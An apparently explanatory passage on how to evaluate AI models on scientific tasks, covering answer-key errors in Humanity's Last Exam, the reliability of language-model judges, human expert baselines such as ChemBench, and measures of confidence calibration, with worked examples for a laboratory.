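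All these figures describe questions that had already been through some cleaning. According to Scale AI's results page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, by April 2025 the organisers had removed the errors that members of the public reported for a reward. The remaining errors don't necessarily mean that contributors were careless. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed the model filter. If each attempt was a separate draft and later review removed no wrong keys, a 3% error rate among the drafts would have been enough to produce a 15.4% error rate after the filter.

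### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and adding to, and Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that they have launched it.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest correction so far and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then decided which questions were sound as they stood, and accepted only 668. Two separate teams proposed repairs for the questions they thought they could fix without changing what was being tested, and the internal experts settled on final versions of 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts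 disagreed or because nobody available had the knowledge or references to settle them.

Fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong, because many repairs affected only the written solution, which isn't used in marking, or fixed notation in the question. But some errors were serious. In one medical question, a patient had a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, instead of the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies.

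One chemistry question was unsolvable as written. It required three protein molecules and three lipid molecules to add up to a measured mass, but the masses it gave made this impossible. In the corrected version, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which leaves 32,350 daltons for each protein. The lipid's mass fits cardiolipin, which is found in mitochondria.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43%. On the questions where they had changed the problem or the answer, it rose from 14% to 52%. These gains imply that about 26% of the text-only questions were changed, since a 38-point gain on that share raises the overall score by 10 points. On the changed questions, the repairs also moved GPT-5.2 from third place, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, to first.

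GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the repaired questions and, these figures imply, about 40% on the unchanged ones. The selection effect would produce this pattern. A sound question got into the exam only if it was hard, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong, and correcting the key made it easy again.

However, the higher scores may be partly misleading, because some of the new keys may contain the models' own mistakes. Models helped to find the faults and suggest the repairs, and the instructions for one repair step included models' earlier answers. Experts made the final decisions, but anyone who has just read a fluent answer may lean towards it. Specialists who had seen neither the old key nor the models' answers could settle this by solving a sample of the repaired questions.

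### How far wrong keys move a score

Suppose 18% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. The questions with correct keys contribute 0.82 × 90%, or 73.8 percentage points, to its score. On the others, it gets credit only when it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its total score is 73.8% if that never happens, and 75.6% if all its mistakes on those questions match the key.

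The model therefore appears to fail about 26 of 100 questions, although it got only 10 wrong. The other 16 or so are correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes by the people who wrote the test. A laboratory that studied all 26 to find the model's weaknesses would spend most of its time on those mistakes.

Errors in the answer key also shrink the measured differences between models. A second model that is right 95% of the time scores 77.9%, so a real difference of 5 points looks like 4. A model that is always right scores 82%, so any model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the test and its key were in its training data.

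If a model never matches a wrong key, its true accuracy is its score divided by the share of keys that are correct. With 18% wrong keys, a score of 73.8% implies an accuracy of 90%. With 15.4% wrong keys, the same score implies 87%, and with 25%, it implies 98%. The organisers' two review rules for biology and chemistry give 18% and 25% wrong keys, so the choice between them could change a model's apparent error rate from one in ten questions to one in sixty.

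This already matters for the leading models. When the exam was released, o1 scored highest of the models the organisers tested on the full set, at 8%. Artificial Analysis' results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026. Nearly all of o1's failures were its own, but with 15.4% of the keys wrong, up to a third of Claude Fable 5's apparent failures could come from the key.

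### Rubrics and the people who write them

Even with a perfect key, a grader has to compare each answer with it. A short program can compare multiple-choice letters. HLE's short answers are harder, since a model may write 0.75 where the key has 3/4, so the organisers used OpenAI's o3-mini as a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. They instructed it to extract the final answer and compare it with the key, without trying to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes the judge's task simple, but any error in the key carries over into the marking.

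For open answers, a rubric like those in LifeSciBench replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with narrower questions that two markers are more likely to agree on. For the laboratory, "states that nitric acid must not go into the organic solvent waste" is a much better criterion than "discusses waste safely", which markers could interpret in many ways.

Good criteria require someone who knows which mistakes matter. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists examine a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. A model developer noted that the answer lacked important detail. A specialist saw that it also got the history wrong, because it left out the main initial test, from which the team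 had learned most of what they later used to improve the array.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted such mistakes into 20 patterns and tried the list with ten more scientists. Without it, the scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers. The list appeared to help them find mistakes they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Ten sessions are too few to show how many more errors a list would catch, but the results suggest that even specialists should use one when marking.

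Expert grading is also slow and expensive, and FrontierScience's research problems alone produced 1,800 long answers per model. A model judge marked those answers, and any such judge needs to be tested on answers whose correct marks are already known.

### A test of the judges

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) ran such a test in November 2026 on perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. They had 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency of a group of cells is or whether one material outperforms another. A program computed every correct answer from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

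Six systems answered each question, giving 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. All six wrote their answers with the same small open model, Qwen3-14B. One relied on the model's memory alone. The other five first searched the scientific literature in different ways, and one of them could also query the database of devices.

Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each judged every answer under three conditions. In the first, the judge received the correct answer and a rule for how close an answer had to be to count as correct. In the second, it received the passages and database results that the system had found. In the third, it received only the question and the answer being judged.

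Raw agreement is a poor measure here. Because 79.6% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything without reading would agree with the truth 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that rejects everything gets exactly 0. Given only the question and answer, Opus judged 84.9% of the answers correctly and passed 23.0% of them. If it had passed the same number at random, it would have passed a correct answer 0.204 × 0.230 of the time and failed a wrong one 0.796 × 0.770 of the time, so it would have been right 66.0% of the time by chance. Its kappa is therefore (0.849 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660), or about 0.56.

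| Judge | Material supplied | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages and database results | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
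| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

When given the correct answer, Opus graded nearly perfectly. Without it, Opus rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and the literature passages hardly helped. This makes sense, since a judge can't confirm the median of hundreds of cells from at most eight passages. But Opus also struggled with questions about a single paper, accepting 30% of the wrong answers even with the passages. A paper may report efficiencies for its best cell, an untreated comparison cell and several variants, and a judge reading an extract can't easily tell which number the question is about.

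Without the correct answers, the Qwen judges ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory, was right only 4.2% of the time, and mostly made up its replies. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%. A developer who trusted either judge would have chosen this system over the one with database access, which was right 52.6% of the time. The judges may have accepted its guesses because Qwen3-14B had written them, and both judges belong to the same model family. Han and colleagues didn't test answers from another family, which would have shown whether this was the cause.

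Opus had a different weakness, which was accepting wrong answers from the system with database access. It accepted 46.6% of them, compared with 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from the systems that searched text. It reported the database system's accuracy as 66.4%, almost 14 points too high. When Opus could read the database queries and their results, it caught some of the errors, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26% of the wrong answers. Judges seem especially likely to miss errors in precise-looking numbers from a database.

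An accurate overall score can hide these grading errors. When given the passages, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, very close to the true 20.4%. It had rejected about 307 correct answers and accepted about 321 wrong ones, so the errors almost cancelled out. Asking it to mark again wouldn't have revealed the problem either. When Han and colleagues had it re-mark 300 answers without the key, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, even though its verdicts were often wrong.

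The study's data aren't public, and its questions come from templates in one field. Many of them ask for statistics that nobody could check by reading a reply, so a judge may do better on, say, a short derivation that shows every step. Six of the 755 computed answers also rest on database records with implausibly high efficiencies, most of them from papers that measured cells under indoor light. Leaving those questions out changes kappa by at most 0.005, so they don't affect the conclusions.

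A rubric gives a judge more help than the question alone but less than a computed number. This study didn't test judges with rubrics, so it would be risky to assume that they perform like Opus with the correct answer.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a laboratory knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is *p*, the judge passes good answers at a rate of *p* × sensitivity and bad ones at a rate of (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Adding these gives the observed pass rate, and solving for *p* gives:

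*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 40% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Out of 1,200 answers, about 400 are good and 800 are bad. The judge passes 360 of the good ones and 120 of the bad ones, for a total of 480, or 40%. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which 120 of the 480 passed answers are bad.

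The corrected rate depends on how accurately the judge's two error rates are estimated. It falls to 29% if the specificity is really 0.80 and rises to 37.5% if it is 0.90. Errors in the estimates matter more when the judge is poor. For Qwen3-14B without being given the correct answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0.13, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of almost eight points in the corrected rate.

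The error rates must also come from the same kind of answers as the ones being scored. Applied to all 4,530 answers, the formula necessarily corrects Opus's reported 23.0% to the true 20.4%, because the error rates come from those same answers. But if a developer used the same rates for the system with database access, the formula would change the reported 66.4% to 95%, much further from the true 52.6%. This is because Opus accepted wrong answers from this system about four times as often as it did on average.

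### Checks for the laboratory

The laboratory could first check its key by having a second safety officer judge 60 of the 200 plans, chosen at random, without seeing the first officer's decisions or the model's. If the two officers agree on all 60, and the second officer's judgement is sound, the key is probably wrong on fewer than 5% of the plans. Where they disagree, a third person can decide. The laboratory should record the number of disagreements both before and after discussion, since HLE's figures of 25% and 18% differ in much the same way.

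The second officer should recheck a random sample of the plans on which the model and the key agree, as well as the plans on which they disagree. Suppose the model matches the key on 184 of 200 plans, and the officers review the other 16 and find that the model was right on 6. The score rises from 92% to 95%. But reviewing the disagreements alone can only raise the score, because it misses any plans on which the model and the key are both wrong. If there are four of those, the true score is 93%. They may also be the most important plans in the test, because they could include hazards that both the officer and the model missed.

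If the laboratory later builds a harder test from the plans that the model got wrong, it should check every answer key. Even if a sample of the original 200 showed 5% errors, the share of wrong keys could be several times higher in the harder test.

To test a judge, specialists should mark some of the same answers by hand without seeing its verdicts. The sample needs plenty of bad answers, because those are used to measure how often the judge accepts a mistake. With 100 bad answers, a specificity of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The laboratory should calculate the error rates separately for each model and each type of task, so that the average doesn't hide a weakness like Opus's with database answers.

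A chemist can also test the judge by planting an error in a good safety comment, such as deleting the warning about nitric acid or changing 5 millilitres to 50, and sending it to the judge with the original. If the judge passes both versions, it isn't detecting the hazard. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers, so the chemist can also test for this by sending longer copies of the same comment with nothing useful added.

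## Comparing models with human experts

Suppose the laboratory has checked its answer key and its grader, and the model still judges 92% of the plans correctly. That is a good score if trained safety officers get 85% of the same plans right, but a poor one if they get 99%. To interpret the model's score, the laboratory needs a human baseline, which is the score of people who take the same test under stated conditions.

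The laboratory's own safety officer can't supply it. The answer key came from that officer's past decisions, so the officer would score close to 100% even if those decisions were bad. (GPQA Diamond's validators have a milder form of this advantage.) The laboratory would have to ask other officers, and set the answer key without using their answers.

### Which experts, under which conditions

"Better than experts" can mean better than a typical expert, better than the best expert who took part, or better than the experts as a group. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much these standards can differ. OpenAI used 108 questions, each of which describes a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience took the test. Their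 median score was 42% and their consensus scored 54%, so a model that scored 48% would beat the typical expert but not the group. All the models in the report scored below 42%.

The more experts take part in a study, the harder it is for a model to beat the best of them. Suppose experts' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 3 experts will score about 74% on average, the best of 19 about 79%, and the best of 100 about 83%. A model that scores 77% would probably beat all the experts in a group of 3 but lose to at least one in a group of 19 or 100.

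Researchers use the word "expert" for people with very different training. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou et al., 2026) uses "domain experts" for chemistry majors at top-ranked universities. Its human experts scored 36.3% on 203 hard questions, compared with 27.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. On SUPERChem, a test from Peking University, second-year students working without books scored 40.3% and GPT-5 scored 38.5%. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker et al., 2026) tested five faculty members and three doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, who averaged 73.3% on 600 questions, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.4.

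Students don't know more chemistry than professors, so differences between the tests must explain much of this pattern. ChemExplain gives four options per question, while many ChemInsight questions require the test-taker to write a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Differences in SMILES performance accounted for about 82% of the variation in the models' overall scores. Much of the human lead on ChemInsight may therefore come from the models' trouble with the notation.

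Human scores also depend on time limits, tools and pay, which test builders rarely describe. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks that use images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

### ChemBench

ChemBench is probably the best-known comparison of language models with chemists. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues at the University of Jena and elsewhere published it in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the group's leader, explains that the group had collected questions to test its own models. The group needed chemists to take the same test because it didn't know whether a score of 20%, 50% or 80% would be impressive.

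The full benchmark has 2,788 questions, 2,544 multiple choice and 244 open-ended. According to Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, a guide to running the test, the questions cover nine areas, including organic chemistry, analytical chemistry, and toxicity and safety. Few chemists would answer all of them, so the group selected a varied subset of 236 for the human comparison.

Nineteen chemists took part. Körner calls them experienced experts in a news article from the university, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*. But the group's leader describes inviting colleagues from the chemistry department and calls participants "the chemistry PhD students in our study". A chemistry doctoral student is an expert compared with most people, but not compared with someone who has worked in the same subfield for twenty years.

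For part of the test, the chemists could use web search and chemistry software, but the models had no such help. The group also tested two agents that had tools, and neither matched the best models.

The chemists and the models saw some questions in different forms. The group stored molecules as SMILES, a text notation that few chemists read fluently, and its website showed the chemists drawings instead. This was sensible, because otherwise the test would have measured how well chemists read SMILES. But it also let the chemists see a molecule's shape, while the models had to work it out from text.

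On average, the best models outscored the best chemist, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost twice as high as that chemist. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, an article on the preprint, reported that models were ahead in every topic. The researchers tested models available in 2024, such as o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023.

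### Where these models failed

One weak area was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists use to work out the structure of a molecule. Hydrogen atoms in equivalent positions give a single signal, so the number of signals depends on the molecule's symmetry. The solvent *p*-xylene is a ring of six carbon atoms with methyl groups on opposite sides. It has ten hydrogen atoms but gives only two signals, one from the six in the methyl groups and one from the four on the ring. A chemist can see this from a drawing, but the symmetry is much harder to spot in the SMILES string, Cc1ccc(C)cc1. o1 correctly answered only 22% of the questions that asked for the number of signals.

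The models also did badly at predicting chemists' preferences. When given two molecules and asked which one a medicinal chemist would rather pursue, they often did no better than chance. Preferences are judgments rather than facts about a molecule, so a model's choice could occasionally be better than the chemist's. But a company should not expect these models to be much good at shortlisting compounds the way its chemists would.

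Models also did poorly on questions about toxicity and safety. Mirza and colleagues point out that chemists look up such facts in specialised databases, so an agent that searches only scientific papers may not find them.

The group also asked several leading models to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were of answering each question correctly. For some models, the ratings were not significantly related to whether the answers were correct. On questions about the safety profiles of chemicals, GPT-4 gave a rating of 1 for the one question it got right and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. A laboratory that checked only the low-confidence answers would have checked the correct one and acted on wrong ones. Seven questions are too few to show that GPT-4 was generally more confident when it was wrong, but they do show that it could give wrong answers high ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's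 ratings were better overall, but on questions about hazard labels they averaged 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong, a difference too small to be useful.

The chemists hesitated more than the models and sometimes said they couldn't answer with certainty. Körner reports that the contrast was especially noticeable on NMR questions, where models gave clear answers that sometimes contained fundamental errors.

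### Breadth, and knowing whom to ask

One reading of ChemBench is that the best models already know more chemistry, across the whole field, than any one person. No chemist has studied all nine areas in depth, and the models led in each of them. Another reading is that the test leaves out chemists' ability to recognize what they don't know and ask a specialist. A polymer chemist with a question about toxicity would normally ask a toxicologist. In a closed test she has to answer alone, and "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong guess.

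ChemExplain's data bear on both readings. Each question shows a molecule or reaction with an observed effect, such as resistance to oxidation, and offers four explanations, each pointing to a different part of the structure. One of the eight experts, a faculty member with over 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions fell outside his main research area.

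| Questions | This chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 340 within his field | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| 260 outside it | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-5.4 wins overall because it is twice as accurate outside his field. Within his field, he makes 20 errors and the model makes 100.

Suppose he answers only the 340 questions in his field and skips the rest. On a closed test he would score 320 out of 600, or 53%, far below GPT-5.4's 76.7%. But he would give only 20 wrong answers, compared with the model's 140. If colleagues answered the other 260 questions as accurately as he answers his own, the team would score 94%. If he passed them to GPT-5.4 instead, the pair would score 90%, better than either alone.

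A simple vote among the eight experts did even better. The correct answer received the most votes on 99.7% of the questions, although no single expert scored above 80%. Experts who missed the same question usually chose different wrong answers, so a wrong answer rarely received the most votes.

These figures need some caution because the split by field comes from one chemist, who labelled the questions himself. If he did so after struggling with them, he may have put more of the hard ones outside his field. The counts of correct answers behind the table (320, 110, 240 and 220) are also all multiples of ten, which is unusual for raw results. Even if the exact numbers are off, a gap of 52 points between a specialist's own field and the rest of chemistry is too large to ignore when someone reports a single "expert" score.

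Both readings therefore seem right, but they matter for different decisions. A chemist working alone may benefit from consulting a model about an unfamiliar subfield. A company with specialists in every relevant field should compare the model with the specialist who would otherwise answer the question.

Kevin Jablonka, who leads the ChemBench group, concluded that AI can add to human expertise "not as a replacement, but as a valuable tool". In its own account, the group is more enthusiastic, comparing the best models to a student who does twice as well as the others in exams and whom any group leader would try hard to recruit. The group also asks what purpose such exams serve if models can pass them so easily.

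### ChemBench on newer models

Later models score much higher. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model of the same name, gives ChemBench scores of 83.4% for Intern-S1, 83.3% for Grok 4, 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.6% for OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark*, the project's early leaderboard, with 49.8%. The versions of the test may differ, so some of the 30-point rise may not be real progress. The newer scores also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' confidence estimates have improved.

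Some basic failures have gone. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested models on 816 short-answer questions about molecules and reactions. Models that reason before answering got 50% to 57% right, compared with 3% to 7% for models that don't. *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a blog post about the same benchmark, reports that GPT-5 was essentially perfect at counting carbon atoms and rings, and made one mistake in 108 questions that required finding the shortest path between two atoms in a SMILES string.

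Other weaknesses lasted longer. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) breaks down the ChemBench results of a system of chemistry agents by topic:

| Topic | Correct |
|---|---|
| General chemistry | 93% |
| Organic chemistry | 85% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 84% |
| Physical chemistry | 82% |
| Technical chemistry | 75% |
| Analytical chemistry | 59% |
| Chemical preference | 56% |

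Even the best model in that comparison scored only about 62% and 60% on the bottom two topics, which include the NMR and preference questions. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do an analytical laboratory's work.

Tests other than ChemBench support the same conclusion. On 42 NMR questions in *LabOPBench* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 29% and 49%. (GPT-6 Astra came later and may do better.) *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on basic questions about small molecules but struggled to predict the outcomes of real reactions, which came from private experimental data. ChemBench can't replace direct tests of products, yields or synthetic routes, according to the review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025). It also contains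 few real calculations, according to Xie, Wang and colleagues, who built *QCBench* (2025), a separate test of 350 numerical problems, for that reason.

### What a human baseline should report

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, described common pitfalls in comparing people with machine-learning systems and recommended giving them matching tasks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned similar advice into a checklist after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but their requirements for human baselines suit any expert test.

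| | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, fields, and education or experience | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | How the testers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

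If developers give no human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues ask them to explain why and to offer another point of comparison, such as score thresholds set by a panel of experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three leading developers against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

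Tired, rushed or unpaid participants may score below their real ability. In a weapons test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But when a laboratory is deciding whether a model can replace a safety officer, the same mistake makes the model look safer to rely on than it is.

ChemExplain suggests adding to the checklist that testers should report experts' scores separately for questions inside and outside their specialty. They should also let experts pass on questions, and count passes separately from errors. Readers could then compare the model with a generalist working alone, a specialist in the question's field, or a chemist who knows when to ask for help.

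For its own baseline, the laboratory could pay an officer from another site to judge the 200 plans at a normal working pace, with the usual reference books and data sheets. Suppose this officer gets 188 right (94%) and the model gets 184 right (92%). The laboratory should then look at the plans that only one of them got right. Say the officer alone was right on 12 and the model alone on 8. If the two were equally good, a split of 20 plans at least this uneven would happen about half the time, so the laboratory can't conclude from this test that the officer is better. But the two do make different mistakes, since the model was right on 8 of the 12 plans the officer misjudged.

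## Testing whether a model knows when it is wrong

The outside officer and the model misjudged different plans, so the laboratory would gain from knowing which of the model's answers to doubt. An officer could then concentrate on the doubtful plans and leave the others to the model. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Suppose the laboratory can choose between three models for its 1,000 plans a year. Model A judges 92% of them correctly and states 92% confidence on every plan. Model B judges 79% correctly. It states 99% confidence on 600 plans and gets 594 of them right, and it states 50% on the other 400 and gets 200 right. Model C gives the same answers as B but states 99% confidence on every plan.

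Assume the officer has time to read 400 plans a year and finds every error in them. With model B, the officer reads the 400 doubtful plans, and only 6 errors get through. With model A, the officer can't tell which plans are more likely to be wrong, so picks 400 at random, catches about 32 of the 80 errors and misses 48. The officer would have to read 925 plans to let only 6 through. With model C, about 124 errors get through. Model B is much easier to work with than model A, even though it is wrong more than twice as often.

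### Three ways to score confidence

Calibration error compares stated confidence with results. The tester sorts the *N* answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin *b*, the tester finds the gap between the share of right answers, *a*, and the average stated confidence, *c*. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*a_b* − *c_b*|

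*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes this as the standard measure of confidence quality. Some testers, including the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. By either formula, models A and B have no calibration error. Model C states 99% confidence and is right 79.4% of the time, so its error is 0.196.

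Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated just by stating its overall accuracy on every question, as model A does. They also warn that calibration depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and gets 98% of biology questions and 82% of chemistry questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of both, but overconfident in chemistry.

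The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p_i* − *o_i*)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 99% confidence, a right answer adds 0.0001 to the sum before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.98. A model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25, however many of its answers are right.

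The third measure is a curve showing how the error rate changes with the share of questions the model answers. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and works out the error rate for the top tenth, the top fifth and so on. Model B's error rate stays at 1% until it has answered 60% of the plans, and then climbs to 21%. Model A's error rate is 8% throughout.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
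|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% | 79% | 79% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.196 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.202 |
| Error rate on the 60% of plans it is surest of | 8% | 1% | 21% |
| Errors left after the officer reads 400 plans | 48 | 6 | 124 |

A has a better Brier score than B because the score rewards accuracy as well as well-calibrated confidence, and B gets far more plans wrong. A is also the better choice for a laboratory with nobody to read plans. A laboratory with an officer to read them should compare the models at the point on the curve that matches the officer's available time.

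### Predicting how experiments turn out

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments and identify which of their predictions to trust. A scientist who could predict outcomes would be able to skip experiments that aren't worth running. Specialists wrote 405 tasks from experiments published after March 2025, too late for the results to be in the models' training data. The tasks cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each describes the set-up and the measurements, and the model predicts the outcome by choosing between options, giving a number or writing a short explanation.

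In one task, researchers give two species of capuchin monkey a series of puzzle boxes with food inside and measure how well the animals tolerate one another while feeding. The model has to pick the likely result. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins are both less tolerant and worse at the puzzles. This finding is in the title of the original paper, so Sehwag and colleagues had good reason to turn off web search for the models.

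They tested 15 models, which scored between 14% and 26%, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring highest. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, scored about 20% on tasks matched to their fields. The marking was strict. A number had to fall within a range that specialists had set, and an explanation had to meet every criterion in its rubric. The rubric for one task, on fear in mice, has seven criteria.

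The models and the experts also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The table shows how often they were right at each rating, with the number of tasks in brackets (for the models, the average over three runs).

| Predictability rating | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 3% (65) | 10% (15) | – | 5% (10) |
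| 2 | 6% (135) | 21% (123) | 9% (64) | 21% (207) |
| 3 | 12% (49) | – | 16% (31) | – |
| 4 | 27% (107) | 31% (142) | 23% (301) | 28% (160) |
| 5 (very feasible) | 76% (49) | 25% (125) | 34% (9) | 14% (28) |

When the experts also received background facts that specialists had chosen for each task, they correctly predicted 80% of the outcomes they rated most predictable. Sehwag and colleagues summarise the models' accuracy as about 20%, whatever rating the models gave. If a laboratory acted on 20 of the experts' top-rated predictions, about 16 would be right, compared with about 4 out of 20 from a typical model.

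The error curves show the difference across the whole range.

| Act on predictions rated | Experts: share of tasks | Experts: error rate | Gemini 3 Pro: share of tasks | Gemini 3 Pro: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 24% | 31% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 39% | 58% | 66% | 72% |
| 2 to 5 | 84% | 76% | 96% | 74% |
| Any | 100% | 80% | 100% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Pro is more accurate than the experts if both have to answer every question. But its curve is almost flat, so nobody could use its ratings to find its good predictions. The experts' curve is steep, though even the best tenth or so of their predictions contains too many errors for a laboratory that can tolerate an error rate of, say, 10%.

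The experts' ratings also predicted where the models would be right. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 48% of the tasks that experts rated 5 and 12% of those they rated 1. Even the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 28% of the tasks rated 5, compared with 12% to 14% at every other rating. Some outcomes follow from established principles, and the models evidently used some of those principles but did not identify which tasks could be answered from them.

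A laboratory could therefore have an expert pick out the planned experiments whose results seem predictable and ask a model to predict only those. The benefit would be small, since the experts themselves answered those tasks correctly 76% of the time. This approach would make sense mainly if an expert can rate a task much faster than answer it. On the tasks that experts rated 1 to 3, however, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 16% of the time and the experts only 6%.

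### Reasons to doubt the contrast

The experts may have looked up earlier papers, which the models could not do. In one published response, an expert predicted a ratio that physicists measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The expert's answer was 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and the expert called the outcome very feasible to predict. To support the prediction, the expert cited an earlier run of the same experiment, in which the ratio was also about 0.4, and particular figures in earlier papers. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for the models but do not report barring the experts from using it. Anyone who has just found an earlier measurement has good reason to rate the next one predictable. A fairer comparison would give the models the same earlier papers, but not the paper whose result they are asked to predict.

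The experts' low accuracy at the bottom of the scale is also odd. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice with three or four options. If the 200 tasks rated 1 or 2 had the same mix, guessing on the multiple-choice ones would have given around 20 right answers, or somewhat fewer if several options could be correct. The experts got only 10 of the 200 right. They may have put little effort into tasks they thought hopeless, which would make their curve steeper and overstate how good their judgement was.

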